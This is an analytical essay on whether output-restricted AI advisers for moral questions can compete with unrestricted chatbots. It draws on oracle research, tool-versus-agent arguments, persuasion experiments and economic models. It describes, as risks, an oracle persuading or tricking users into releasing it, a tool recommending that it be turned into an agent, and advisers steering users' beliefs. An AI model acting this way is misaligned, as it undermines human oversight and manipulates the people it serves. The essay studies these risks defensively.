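# Whether restricted AI advisers can survive competition from unrestricted ones

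## What a restricted AI adviser is, and who would have to keep using it

A restricted AI adviser is an AI system that answers questions within limits its designers set to reduce its power to persuade. It might give only a yes or no, a single number, or results that a person can verify without trusting the system. Ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are unrestricted in this sense. They have rules about dangerous topics, but they may answer at any length, argue a case, recommend a course of action and keep the conversation going.

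AI safety researchers first proposed limiting an AI to narrow outputs to stop a dangerous system from persuading people to release it. The same restriction could protect moral reflection, the effort of a person or a society to work out what it ought to value and do. But the protection works only while people keep using the restricted adviser, and fuller advice will usually be available elsewhere.

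### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose a finance minister has to decide how much weight public investment should give to future generations. Economists often express part of this question as a yearly discount rate on wellbeing. At 1 percent a year, a harm a century from now counts for about 37 percent as much as the same harm today, and at 0.1 percent, about 90 percent. The form of an adviser's answer heavily affects what the minister gets from it.

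| Form of output | What the minister receives | What she can check | What could still steer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "No", when she asks whether distance in time alone makes a harm matter less | Nothing in the answer itself | Her own readiness to defer |
| A number | "0.1 percent a year" | What the rate implies, but not why it is right | The same, plus the pull of a precise figure |
| A checkable calculation | A worked sum for each rate, or a proof that certain principles entail a rate | Every step | The choice of what to calculate and from which premises |
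| An open conversation | Pages of argument, replies to her doubts and a recommendation | Some of the facts, with effort | Selection, framing, tone and sheer volume |

The yes or no and the number are low-bandwidth outputs, meaning they carry very little information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from a list of 32 carries five. An adviser can hide little in one bit, but it also can't give the minister its reasons, so the answer helps her only if she is willing to defer to it or takes it as a prompt to think again.

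A restricted adviser's output can be much longer if readers can check it, because its safety then rests on their ability to verify it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, suggests that near-future systems could help to write formal philosophical proofs. In 1955, for example, the economist John Harsanyi proved from a few conditions on rational preference that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' welfare. Anyone with the training can check the derivation, but they must decide separately whether to accept the conditions. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it would not tell a minister how much each person's welfare should count.

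A restriction can also limit the adviser's role. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would allow AI in ethical deliberation only in the "context of discovery", the exploratory stage where people gather ideas and options, and not in justification, where they decide which ideas hold up. The minister's adviser could then list considerations about future generations but not rank them. This limit is looser than a word count because the adviser could still steer the minister by leaving considerations off the list.

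### The oracle proposals

The idea of a restricted AI adviser goes back to work on "oracles", AIs that act in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. The main one is that answers also affect the world, so a capable enough system might trick, bribe or persuade its users into giving it more control.

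*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes worst-case assumptions about the system. It is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises a reward, and gets the highest possible reward for escaping. At least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, so an unrestricted oracle gives that answer. The paper then offers two designs that remain useful under these assumptions.

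Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list of outputs that users believe to be harmless. Its reward must depend on the current answer alone, since otherwise it could build a harmful message out of a series of harmless ones. Splitting a question between oracles carries a similar risk. Suppose users trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask two oracles for five bits each and cannot verify the first half before they see the second, the pair could deliver a dangerous ten-bit message. This matters in ordinary use too, since a minister who asks an adviser two hundred yes-or-no questions in one afternoon could receive a two-hundred-bit message.

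The counterfactual oracle may answer at greater length, but it has no motive to manipulate. On rare, random occasions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value to emerge and scores the oracle against it. On every other occasion the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone looks. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

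where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, I equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, a formula such as −(F − o)² whose average is highest when o is the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects F to be in a world where nobody reads its answer. Manipulating a reader earns it nothing.

Moral questions fit both designs badly. The counterfactual oracle needs a fact that turns up later, and no later event will settle how much weight future generations should get. The low-bandwidth oracle is more flexible because its users can score it by their own later judgement. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, as when a forecast that a share price will rise prompts investors to buy. A moral question put to a trusted machine looks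 like a question of this type. If citizens accept a low discount rate because the adviser endorsed it, their later approval is poor evidence that the adviser was right.

The purpose of the restrictions has also shifted. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to prevent escape, but a system that stays in its box and has no goal of escaping can still lead a society to a mistaken moral view.

### Why narrow the advice at all

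The worry is steering, which is changing someone's conclusions other than by giving them good reasons, whether or not anyone intends it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

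If people could reliably identify manipulation, they could filter it out and let everything else through. Limiting the form of answers is a cruder substitute because it removes good reasons along with bad ones. The restriction cost is the value a user gives up by choosing the restricted adviser over the unrestricted one, and it could be large for a hard moral question.

Moral advice is also a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A minister who accepts a bad bridge design will probably find out, but one who accepts a bad discount rate may never know. The essay on philosophical proofs proposes only that AI help write them. It warns that training AI to get better at philosophy may also make it better at persuading people of false positions, because it is so hard to tell whether a position is correct. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post by another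 AI safety writer, suggests that the larger risk may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from damaging how they reflect.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a way to vet the adviser instead of narrowing it. Developers would find out which AI methods do best on questions with verifiable answers, then use those methods on philosophical questions whose answers can't be verified. This would leave the adviser free to argue at length. The approach depends on skill carrying over from the first kind of question to the second, which is plausible but hard to confirm because the philosophical answers are hard to check.

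### How persuasive an unrestricted AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

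Compared with that control, randomly recruited laypeople shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top tenth or so of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and debaters who had reached the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. The AI systems averaged about 13.9 points. Debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

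One condition came close to testing a restricted adviser. The researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

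A cap on length and speed reduces persuasive power, but it left this AI about as persuasive as coached debating champions, which is a lot of influence for something meant to be safe. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so their result does not show how much each contributed. They also did not test answers as narrow as yes or no.

The same condition gives early evidence of what users lose when an adviser is restricted. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100 under the cap, and enjoyment fell by about 6. Conversations with the capped AI lasted as many turns as those with the uncapped one, but the participants were paid to take the survey and had not been offered the uncapped version as an alternative.

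There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The AI was instructed to persuade, which an honest adviser would not be, and an opinion on British policy is a smaller matter than a considered moral view. The AI's effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People consult an adviser repeatedly, and it is unclear from the experiments whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

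### Who keeps to a restriction, and what holds them to it

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that once humanity has made itself safe from existential catastrophe, it should enter a "Long Reflection" to settle major moral questions before taking irreversible steps. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notice of the book describes this as a period for working out what the best kind of future would be. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years, and critics dispute whether anyone could put off the big decisions that long. Restrictions on AI advisers might not last even the shortest of these periods. A restriction with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

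Whether a restricted AI adviser lasts depends on who has to keep using it. That may be a single user, an institution such as a finance ministry or a parliament, or a state. Any of them may keep using it because they find it attractive, because a rule requires it, or because they have agreed to do so with others who accept the same limit.

A private person thinking over what she owes her grandchildren can open another chatbot in seconds, so whether she keeps using a restricted adviser depends mostly on whether she prefers it. A ministry can require its officials to use the restricted adviser when they set the discount rate, but the officials have phones, and some will consult an unrestricted one anyway. This leakage can make the rule ineffective even when everyone formally obeys it. A state can bind its own agencies by law but has no authority over a rival state, so between states the restriction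 depends on agreement, or on each state's belief that it loses little by keeping it.

Developers also matter, because they decide which alternatives people can switch to. Even if all the large developers agreed to restrict their advisers, there would still be open-weight models, which anyone can run and alter because their parameters are published. There is also an older argument that limited systems tend to lose to freer ones wherever the two compete.

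### The comparable cases

Nobody appears to have run a restricted adviser for moral reflection at scale, so the evidence on whether people would stick with one comes from cases that are only partly similar.

- Flattering and neutral chatbots offer individual users a choice between advice that pleases them and advice that may serve them better. The flattering kind shows sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. But the neutral chatbot converses just as freely, so the user who picks it gives up praise and keeps the explanations.
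- AI tutors that withhold answers put an institution in the position of supplying a deliberately limited assistant while a fuller one is a click away. Their purpose is to make students practise, however, and schoolwork usually has a right answer that a teacher can mark.
- Military contracts with use limits show how a state responds when a supplier builds restrictions into an AI system that the state wants. Those restrictions govern what the state may do with the system, and they leave untouched how far the system may persuade the officials who use it.

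## How a restriction makes an adviser less competitive

The argument that limited AI systems lose to freer ones grew out of a dispute over whether AI should act at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between "tools" and "agents". Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

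Karnofsky described such a system as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data, and then either summarises the result for a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Because programmers can usually separate these steps, he expected even very capable AI to run as a tool by default and to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" that way. He saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, because a tool has no goal that misleading its user would serve.

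He also considered the objection that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone willing to take that risk for a quick gain would also ignore theories of safe design, so the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures may be the right remedy, but they don't reduce the competitive pressure.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents concerns what a system may do, whereas a restricted adviser is limited in what it may say. His tool can write its summary at any length and in any style, so a chatbot that gives the finance minister ten pages on the discount rate and leaves the decision to her is both a tool and an unrestricted adviser. The arguments about tools and agents therefore need some adapting before they apply to restricted advice.

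### The superset argument

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents because agents are better at acting and also become more intelligent. Gwern's simplest argument is that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always choose only to communicate. The agent therefore does at least as well as the tool, and better whenever action helps. Gwern calls this a "trivial proof", provided the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

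The reasoning applies to limits on output almost unchanged. Let R be the set of answers open to a restricted adviser and U the larger set open to an unrestricted one, so that every answer in R is also in U. If V(o) is the value of answer o to the user, then

max V(o) over U ≥ max V(o) over R.

An unrestricted chatbot can write ten pages on the discount rate or reply with only "0.1 percent a year", but an adviser limited to a number can't write the ten pages. The unrestricted adviser therefore has better answers available when the minister wants reasons, and the same answer available when she wants only a figure. But this comparison is between the best answers available to each adviser, which may not be the answers they give.

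### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern next argues that tools are slowed down by the people who must review their results and act on them, who soon become the slowest part of the process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a person takes up a share f of the total time, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/f times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so a better algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

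The handicap from requiring a human check grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a policy analysis and an official takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check cuts the total from ten hours to nine, making the office about 11 percent faster. If the AI then becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes about five minutes while the check still takes an hour. An office that drops the check now works about twelve times as fast as one that keeps it.

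People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks, that the opposing chess program could exploit.

This part of the argument applies fully to checkable output when a person has to check it. It applies less well to low-bandwidth output, because the minister can read a single number faster than ten pages. But she then has to spend time working out the reasoning that the ten pages would have contained, or asking the adviser a long series of narrow questions. Moral reflection also differs from trading because its purpose is to think the matter over. Delay puts the minister at a competitive disadvantage only if someone else can use the time against her.

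Gwern makes a related point that matters more for moral advice. The more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. An adviser that gives only checkable results could therefore keep to its restriction for years while protecting people less and less, because nobody reads the proofs.

### Whether freedom makes the adviser more intelligent

Gwern also argues, more surprisingly, that freedom to act makes a system better at answering questions. "Action" here includes choices a system makes while it computes or learns, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on (attention), how long to work on a problem (adaptive computation), and which examples it will learn most from (active learning). On one toy problem that Gwern cites, active learning reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).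 For an error rate of 1 percent, that is roughly 7 examples instead of 100, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms.

The Go-playing system AlphaGo shows how much weaker a system can be when it is limited to imitating humans. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

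Limits on output leave nearly all of an adviser's ways of gaining knowledge untouched. A restricted adviser can search, simulate and choose its own training data, work for a week on a minister's question about the discount rate, and then answer "0.1 percent". It may know as much as its unrestricted rival, but it can pass on less of what it knows and learn less from the user. It can't ask the minister whether she means the welfare of future people or their income, and it gets less feedback about which explanations helped her.

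Feedback from users can also teach a system to steer them. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommendation system, which had until then predicted the next video a user would watch. Engineers replaced this with a method that accounts for how each recommendation affects what the user does later. The speaker called the new method YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering familiar content. Karnofsky's distinction between summarising and executing would not have ruled this out, because a recommender only produces output. The gain came from influencing users, an ability that a restricted adviser is designed to lack.

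Events since 2012 have mostly supported Gwern's view. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Drexler (2019), whom Gwern lists as a dissenter, expected in *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow, tool-like services would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

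### A break-even condition

Whether a particular user will leave a restricted adviser depends on more than the quality of its help. She also has to consider the risk of being steered. The condition below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A user keeps the restricted adviser if

a × d × p × h ≥ q_U − q_R.

The right-hand side is the restriction cost, where q_U is the value of the unrestricted adviser's help and q_R is the value of the restricted adviser's. On the left, p is the added chance that the unrestricted adviser steers her to a wrong conclusion and h is the harm if it does, so p times h is the expected harm. Multiplying this by a, the share of the harm she bears herself, and d, the share of the risk she perceives, reduces it to the amount that enters her decision.

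Suppose the unrestricted adviser has quality q_U = 100, the restricted one has quality q_R = 85, and switching to the unrestricted adviser carries a probability p = 0.1 of causing harm h = 300. Switching then gains 15 in quality but adds an expected harm of 30, so it does more harm than good overall. The user's own calculation can still favor switching.

| Share of the harm she bears (a) | Expected harm to her (a × p × h) | Share of the risk she must perceive to stay (d) |
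|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | At least 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | At least 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.5, which means exaggerating the risk |

A user who bears all the harm stays with the restricted adviser if she perceives at least half the risk. A user who bears a fifth of the harm leaves even if she perceives the risk accurately, because her 6 points of harm are less than the 15 points of help she would give up by staying. Warnings and education would not keep her, since she already understands the risk.

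The value of a varies widely between moral questions. Someone deciding whether to forgive her brother will live with most of the consequences. If the finance minister sets the discount rate too high, nearly all the harm falls on people not yet born, and her own share is close to zero. The restriction is therefore least likely to hold on the questions where a mistake would affect the most people.

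### How a persuasive adviser changes the calculation

The condition treats d as a fixed fact about the user, but the unrestricted adviser can change it. When the adviser steers her successfully, she feels she has learned something, so she gets no warning. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, were poor judges of how much of what they heard was false. She may also ask the adviser how risky it is, and a fluent, modest reply will reassure her whether or not the reassurance is justified.

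Suppose she starts with d = 0.6 and a = 1. She estimates the expected harm at 18, which is more than 15, so she stays with the restricted adviser. A colleague then shows her the unrestricted one. After a few helpful conversations with it, her d drops to 0.4, her estimate of the expected harm falls to 12, and she switches. She is unlikely to switch back, because each further conversation can lower d again, and the restricted adviser can't argue for itself when it can only answer yes or no.

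All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. If a developer trains an adviser on user ratings, and users rate it higher when they feel they can trust it, the training will favour whatever makes them feel that way. An honest adviser may lower d too, by being right most of the time. But d then depends on how trustworthy the adviser seems, and the user cannot independently measure how trustworthy it is.

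The same problem affects q_U and q_R. Moral advice is a credence good, so the user can act only on how valuable the help seems to her. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment thought they had learned less when researchers capped the length and speed of the AI's responses, and they may really have learned somewhat less. But if a persuasive style made the unrestricted help look worth 110 when it was worth 100, the restriction would appear to reduce the help's value by 25 instead of 15, and a user who bore all the harm would have to perceive at least 83 percent of the risk to stay with the restricted adviser. Experiments that let people choose between chatbots measure these apparent values, which may differ considerably from the real ones.

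### Does the larger system restrain itself?

The superset argument also has a gap. In the illustration, if we count the harm to everybody, the unrestricted adviser is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and the restricted adviser is worth 85. The unrestricted adviser is worth less even though it could have given every answer the restricted one gave.

This is possible because the adviser chooses the answer, and it may not choose according to the user's interests. Suppose its training rewards some other quantity W, such as high ratings or long conversations. The user then receives the answer in U with the highest W, which may have a low V. Adding possible answers never lowers the best V available, but it can lower the V that the user gets. The superset argument holds if users can trust the larger system to restrain itself and give the short answer when that would serve them better. Gwern's own condition about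 learning when to stop acting involves the same difficulty. More data would satisfy that condition only if the data showed which answers were good for the user, and nobody has a reliable source of such data for moral questions.

A user might restrict an ordinary chatbot herself by telling it to answer only yes or no. But when an answer puzzles her, she can lift the restriction by asking why. A limit imposed from outside prevents this, and also protects her from an adviser that has learned when to offer more context.

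The superset argument becomes strong again wherever developers can make p very small by other means. If vetting could establish that an unrestricted adviser almost never steers people, a restriction would reduce help by 15 points and prevent almost no steering. The case for restricting moral advice therefore depends, at least for now, on doubting that vetting can establish this.

Restricted systems can also become less restricted over time. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that a tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal can include itself in the plan as an especially useful resource. It might suggest that its owners turn it into an agent, or arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice, which has much the same effect. An adviser limited to yes or no can't write such a plan, but it can answer "yes" if a ministry asks whether to relax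 the limit.

The push may come from people instead. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he usually writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps has moved some way in this direction, since Google presumably tests versions of it on users to maximise usage. A company that sold a restricted moral adviser would have similar reasons to adjust whatever the restriction left open, such as the order of the options on a list.

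### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues make the most developed argument that an AI system can remain useful without agency. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The training objective rewards good explanations of the data and has a single best solution. The team expects more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it both more accurate and safer.

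Bengio and colleagues foresee their system helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and supporting research on safer ways to build still more capable AI. The first use answers part of Gwern's case. Gwern holds that a system has to act to find the most informative data, while Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, which people can then carry out. This removes the need for an agent in the laboratory, but the work still has to wait for people, and by Amdahl's law that delay limits how much faster AI can speed up the whole process.

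As an adviser, a Scientist AI would be less restricted than an oracle that answers only yes or no. It would summarise its reasons, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify each one in more depth. The protection comes from removing the system's incentive to steer events. One way to do this is to have it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence, so that it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. A second copy of the system could also withhold any answer that would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, for instance by swaying an election.

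In the break-even condition, the design tries to reduce p while keeping q_R close to q_U. If it worked, users would have little reason to leave. The 2025 paper is a research plan that argues for the design without equations. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, announced a mathematical framework for an honest predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio led the team that wrote the framework. A proof that such a predictor is honest would be valuable, but it would not show that people prefer the predictor to an agent that also books flights and writes code.

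Moral questions are harder for a Scientist AI than scientific ones. An overview on LawZero's research page starts from the idea that scientific theories describe what is and do not prescribe what ought to be. A Scientist AI could tell a minister how a discount rate of 0.1 percent would affect investment, or how likely economists are to endorse it. To say whether the rate is right, it would need evidence about moral truth, and people disagree about whether any exists. The safeguard against undue influence has a similar problem, because good moral advice is supposed to influence people, and somebody has to write guidelines on which influence is acceptable.

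### What an economy gives up by keeping AI as a tool

If Gwern is right, a whole society that keeps its AI systems as tools should pay a price in growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated that price by comparing two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can multiply. Output in the two worlds is

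Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

where K is capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace. The exponent α is 0.35. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. For ω, the range was 1 to 10.

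The economy grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. The mean gap between the two worlds was 3.8 percentage points, but the median was 2.6 because a few simulations with explosive growth pulled up the mean. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World did better in about 2 percent of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

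These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved AI safety and control, that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political backlash. Sytsma also acknowledges that Tool World's slower growth is unsurprising, because human population growth limits it by construction. The results are best read as an upper estimate of the temptation to build agents.

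Sytsma then estimates that, to make up for the growth lost through 2045, the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output, depending on attitudes to risk. That is not much if the alternative carries a serious chance of catastrophe. But the calculation assumes a planner who counts all the benefits (a = 1). A state that counted only a fifth of them would need the total to be five times as large, or 6 to 14 years' output. Sytsma also estimates that if agents could start to replicate a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60 percent of a year's output. Models of races between developers assume a prize of this kind.

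The RAND gap is the growth lost by limiting what AI may do. The equations have no term for the length or form of an AI's answers, and Tool World could be full of persuasive chatbots. A government could therefore let agents work in factories and laboratories and restrict only the advisers that its officials consult on moral questions, without reducing growth much. This would be difficult in practice because one general-purpose model can do both jobs. Restricting the model itself would sacrifice much of the growth, but officials would still have the unrestricted version on their computers if the government restricted only its use in moral deliberation.

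## What rivals can gain from unrestricted advice in moral reflection

A trading firm with a slow algorithm loses money, and an army with poor intelligence loses battles. Markets and battles don't test moral judgments such as the choice of a discount rate, so it is unclear what a rival would gain by using unrestricted advisers for moral reflection while others used restricted ones. If the gain is small, the pressure that pushes companies from tools to agents might have little effect on moral reflection.

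### How much delay costs

The case for a long reflection gives a reason to think that rivals would gain little from unrestricted advice. Ord places the Long Reflection after humanity has made itself safe and before it sets out to achieve its potential. He thinks people need to be confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that could prove irreversible, such as genetically improving human biology, but they don't need to finish moral philosophy first. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has suggested that the period might last a million years, thinks time is not scarce once extinction risk is close to zero. The economist Robin Hanson quotes both men in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), which attacks the proposal. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* includes a description of perhaps 10 billion people spending tens of thousands of years debating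 what is of value, with far better technology than today's but without setting out for the stars in the meantime.

The case for this patience is that waiting gives up some of the good that a larger civilisation would have done, while a wrong irreversible choice could give up nearly all of it. If each year of delay loses a fraction δ of the future's value, then waiting T years is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a ruinous choice by more than about δ × T. For illustration, if δ is one in a billion, waiting ten thousand years loses one part in 100,000 of that value, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than 0.001 percentage points. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion among effective altruists, traces the reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that cutting existential risk by a couple of percent would be worth millennia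 of delay.

By this estimate, people who use restricted advisers seem to lose little. If the restrictions made reflection ten times slower, a question that would have taken a century would take a millennium, and at the same δ the loss from the extra 900 years would be less than one part in a million.

But the calculation covers only questions that can wait, and the minister has to set a discount rate for this year's budget. It also treats humanity as a single actor, an approach Ord describes as "casting humanity as a coherent agent". A state could agree that humanity loses almost nothing by waiting and still fear losing its own share. If one country reflects for a thousand years while another starts settling other star systems in the first decade, the total available to humanity barely shrinks, but most of it may belong to the second country.

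### Making everyone wait

Hanson argues that nobody could make everyone wait without a world government. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Cars, for example, reshaped cities without anyone deciding that they should. Preventing such changes for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life almost everywhere, not just stopping a few exceptional events such as nuclear wars and pandemics. Ord hopes to avoid a world government, and guesses that humanity could become secure with the bare minimum of binding constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody else. If Hanson is right, such light constraints would not stop the rest of the world from changing.

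Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block that indefinitely. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that the institutions needed for the reflection would have to stop people from acting in their rational self-interest. He also asks why a humanity that could sustain a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

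One commenter in the forum discussion would allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle and the search for truth still governs the long-term direction. A reply objected that reversibility depends on how much difficulty is acceptable. If no difficulty is too great, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

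Others pointed out that technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years at a time, and that many people still prefer things as they are. This is weak support, because early societies were not turning down inventions they knew how to make. In a harder case from another commenter, researchers learn to stop ageing. It is difficult to believe that societies would then fund Alzheimer's research but ban any treatment that extends life past 120 until philosophers had settled whether people should be ageless. One commenter accepted much of the criticism and found a reflection that might go on forever worrying, but preferred it to AI destroying humanity or to economic competition reshaping people's values without limit.

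The most practical suggestion was a decades-long moratorium on transformative AI, lasting until governments reach some consensus. Other progress would continue more slowly. Hanson allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times", and restricting advisers on moral questions would be a modest limit of this kind. However, the delay is harmless only while something else stops rivals from taking irreversible steps, so the restriction depends on a second, much harder agreement. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a related proposal, concedes that people are currently quite bad at complex, large-scale coordination.

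Humanity may also be unable to become safe first and reflect later. The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection notes that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open are in tension. For instance, a global body strong enough to prevent catastrophe would already embody answers to some of the questions people meant to leave open.

### Competing for adherents

Even if every group held back from irreversible action, the groups would keep trying to change one another's minds, and humanity's eventual decision would depend on whose views had spread. A reader commenting on Hanson's post warns that the ideas that spread best could dominate a long reflection.

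Beth Barnes describes how AI could bring this about in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas but does not claim to represent his views. Ideologies already compete, and the successful ones are partly those whose members are pressed to recruit others and raise their children as believers. This selection is fairly weak at present because children drift away from their parents' beliefs, luck plays a part, and ideas that fit the facts have some advantage. Highly persuasive AI would help a group keep its members and pass on its doctrine accurately, so an ideology's success would depend more on how hard its followers promote it and less on whether it is true. People would then fear that a rival's AI might manipulate them or their children, and would shut it out. In the extreme case, society would split into isolated groups that can't reason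 together, or settle into stable authoritarianism.

If a group limited to restricted advisers loses a share a of its members to a rival group each year and gains a share b of the rival's members, and these rates stay constant, its share of the combined membership settles at b / (a + b). Two groups that start equal stay equal when both rates are 1 percent. If the rival's persuasive advisers raise a to 2 percent, the restricted group falls to about 34 percent after a century and levels off at a third. If they also stop most of the rival's members from leaving, so that b drops to 0.1 percent, the restricted group falls to about 10 percent after a century and eventually levels off below 5 percent. These rates are invented, but in this example the rival gains more from keeping its members than from recruiting faster.

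In practice, rates of conversion have been low. Barnes cites a finding that about 5 percent of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and studies in which propaganda moved vote shares by only a point or two. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Barnes suggests that a limited supply of personal attention has held persuasion back. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than broadcasts do, and an AI companion or assistant could offer everyone such attention for hours a day. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects fade, but this is only partly reassuring. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if the person comes to trust the AI above other sources and returns before the effect wears off.

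Barnes was writing when GPT-3 was current and was tentative about these claims. The post gives a 30 percent chance that a trusted, persuasive assistant becomes technically possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, but calls such numbers "very made-up". It also rates the whole threat as perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard failures to align AI.

If a group restricts only its own advisers, its rivals' advisers can still reach its members. The group could block those advisers, but that would create the isolation that Barnes fears and cut its members off from outsiders who might correct them. If it stays open, it risks losing members to groups whose advisers persuade more aggressively. In both cases, it gives up a way to keep members that its rivals still have.

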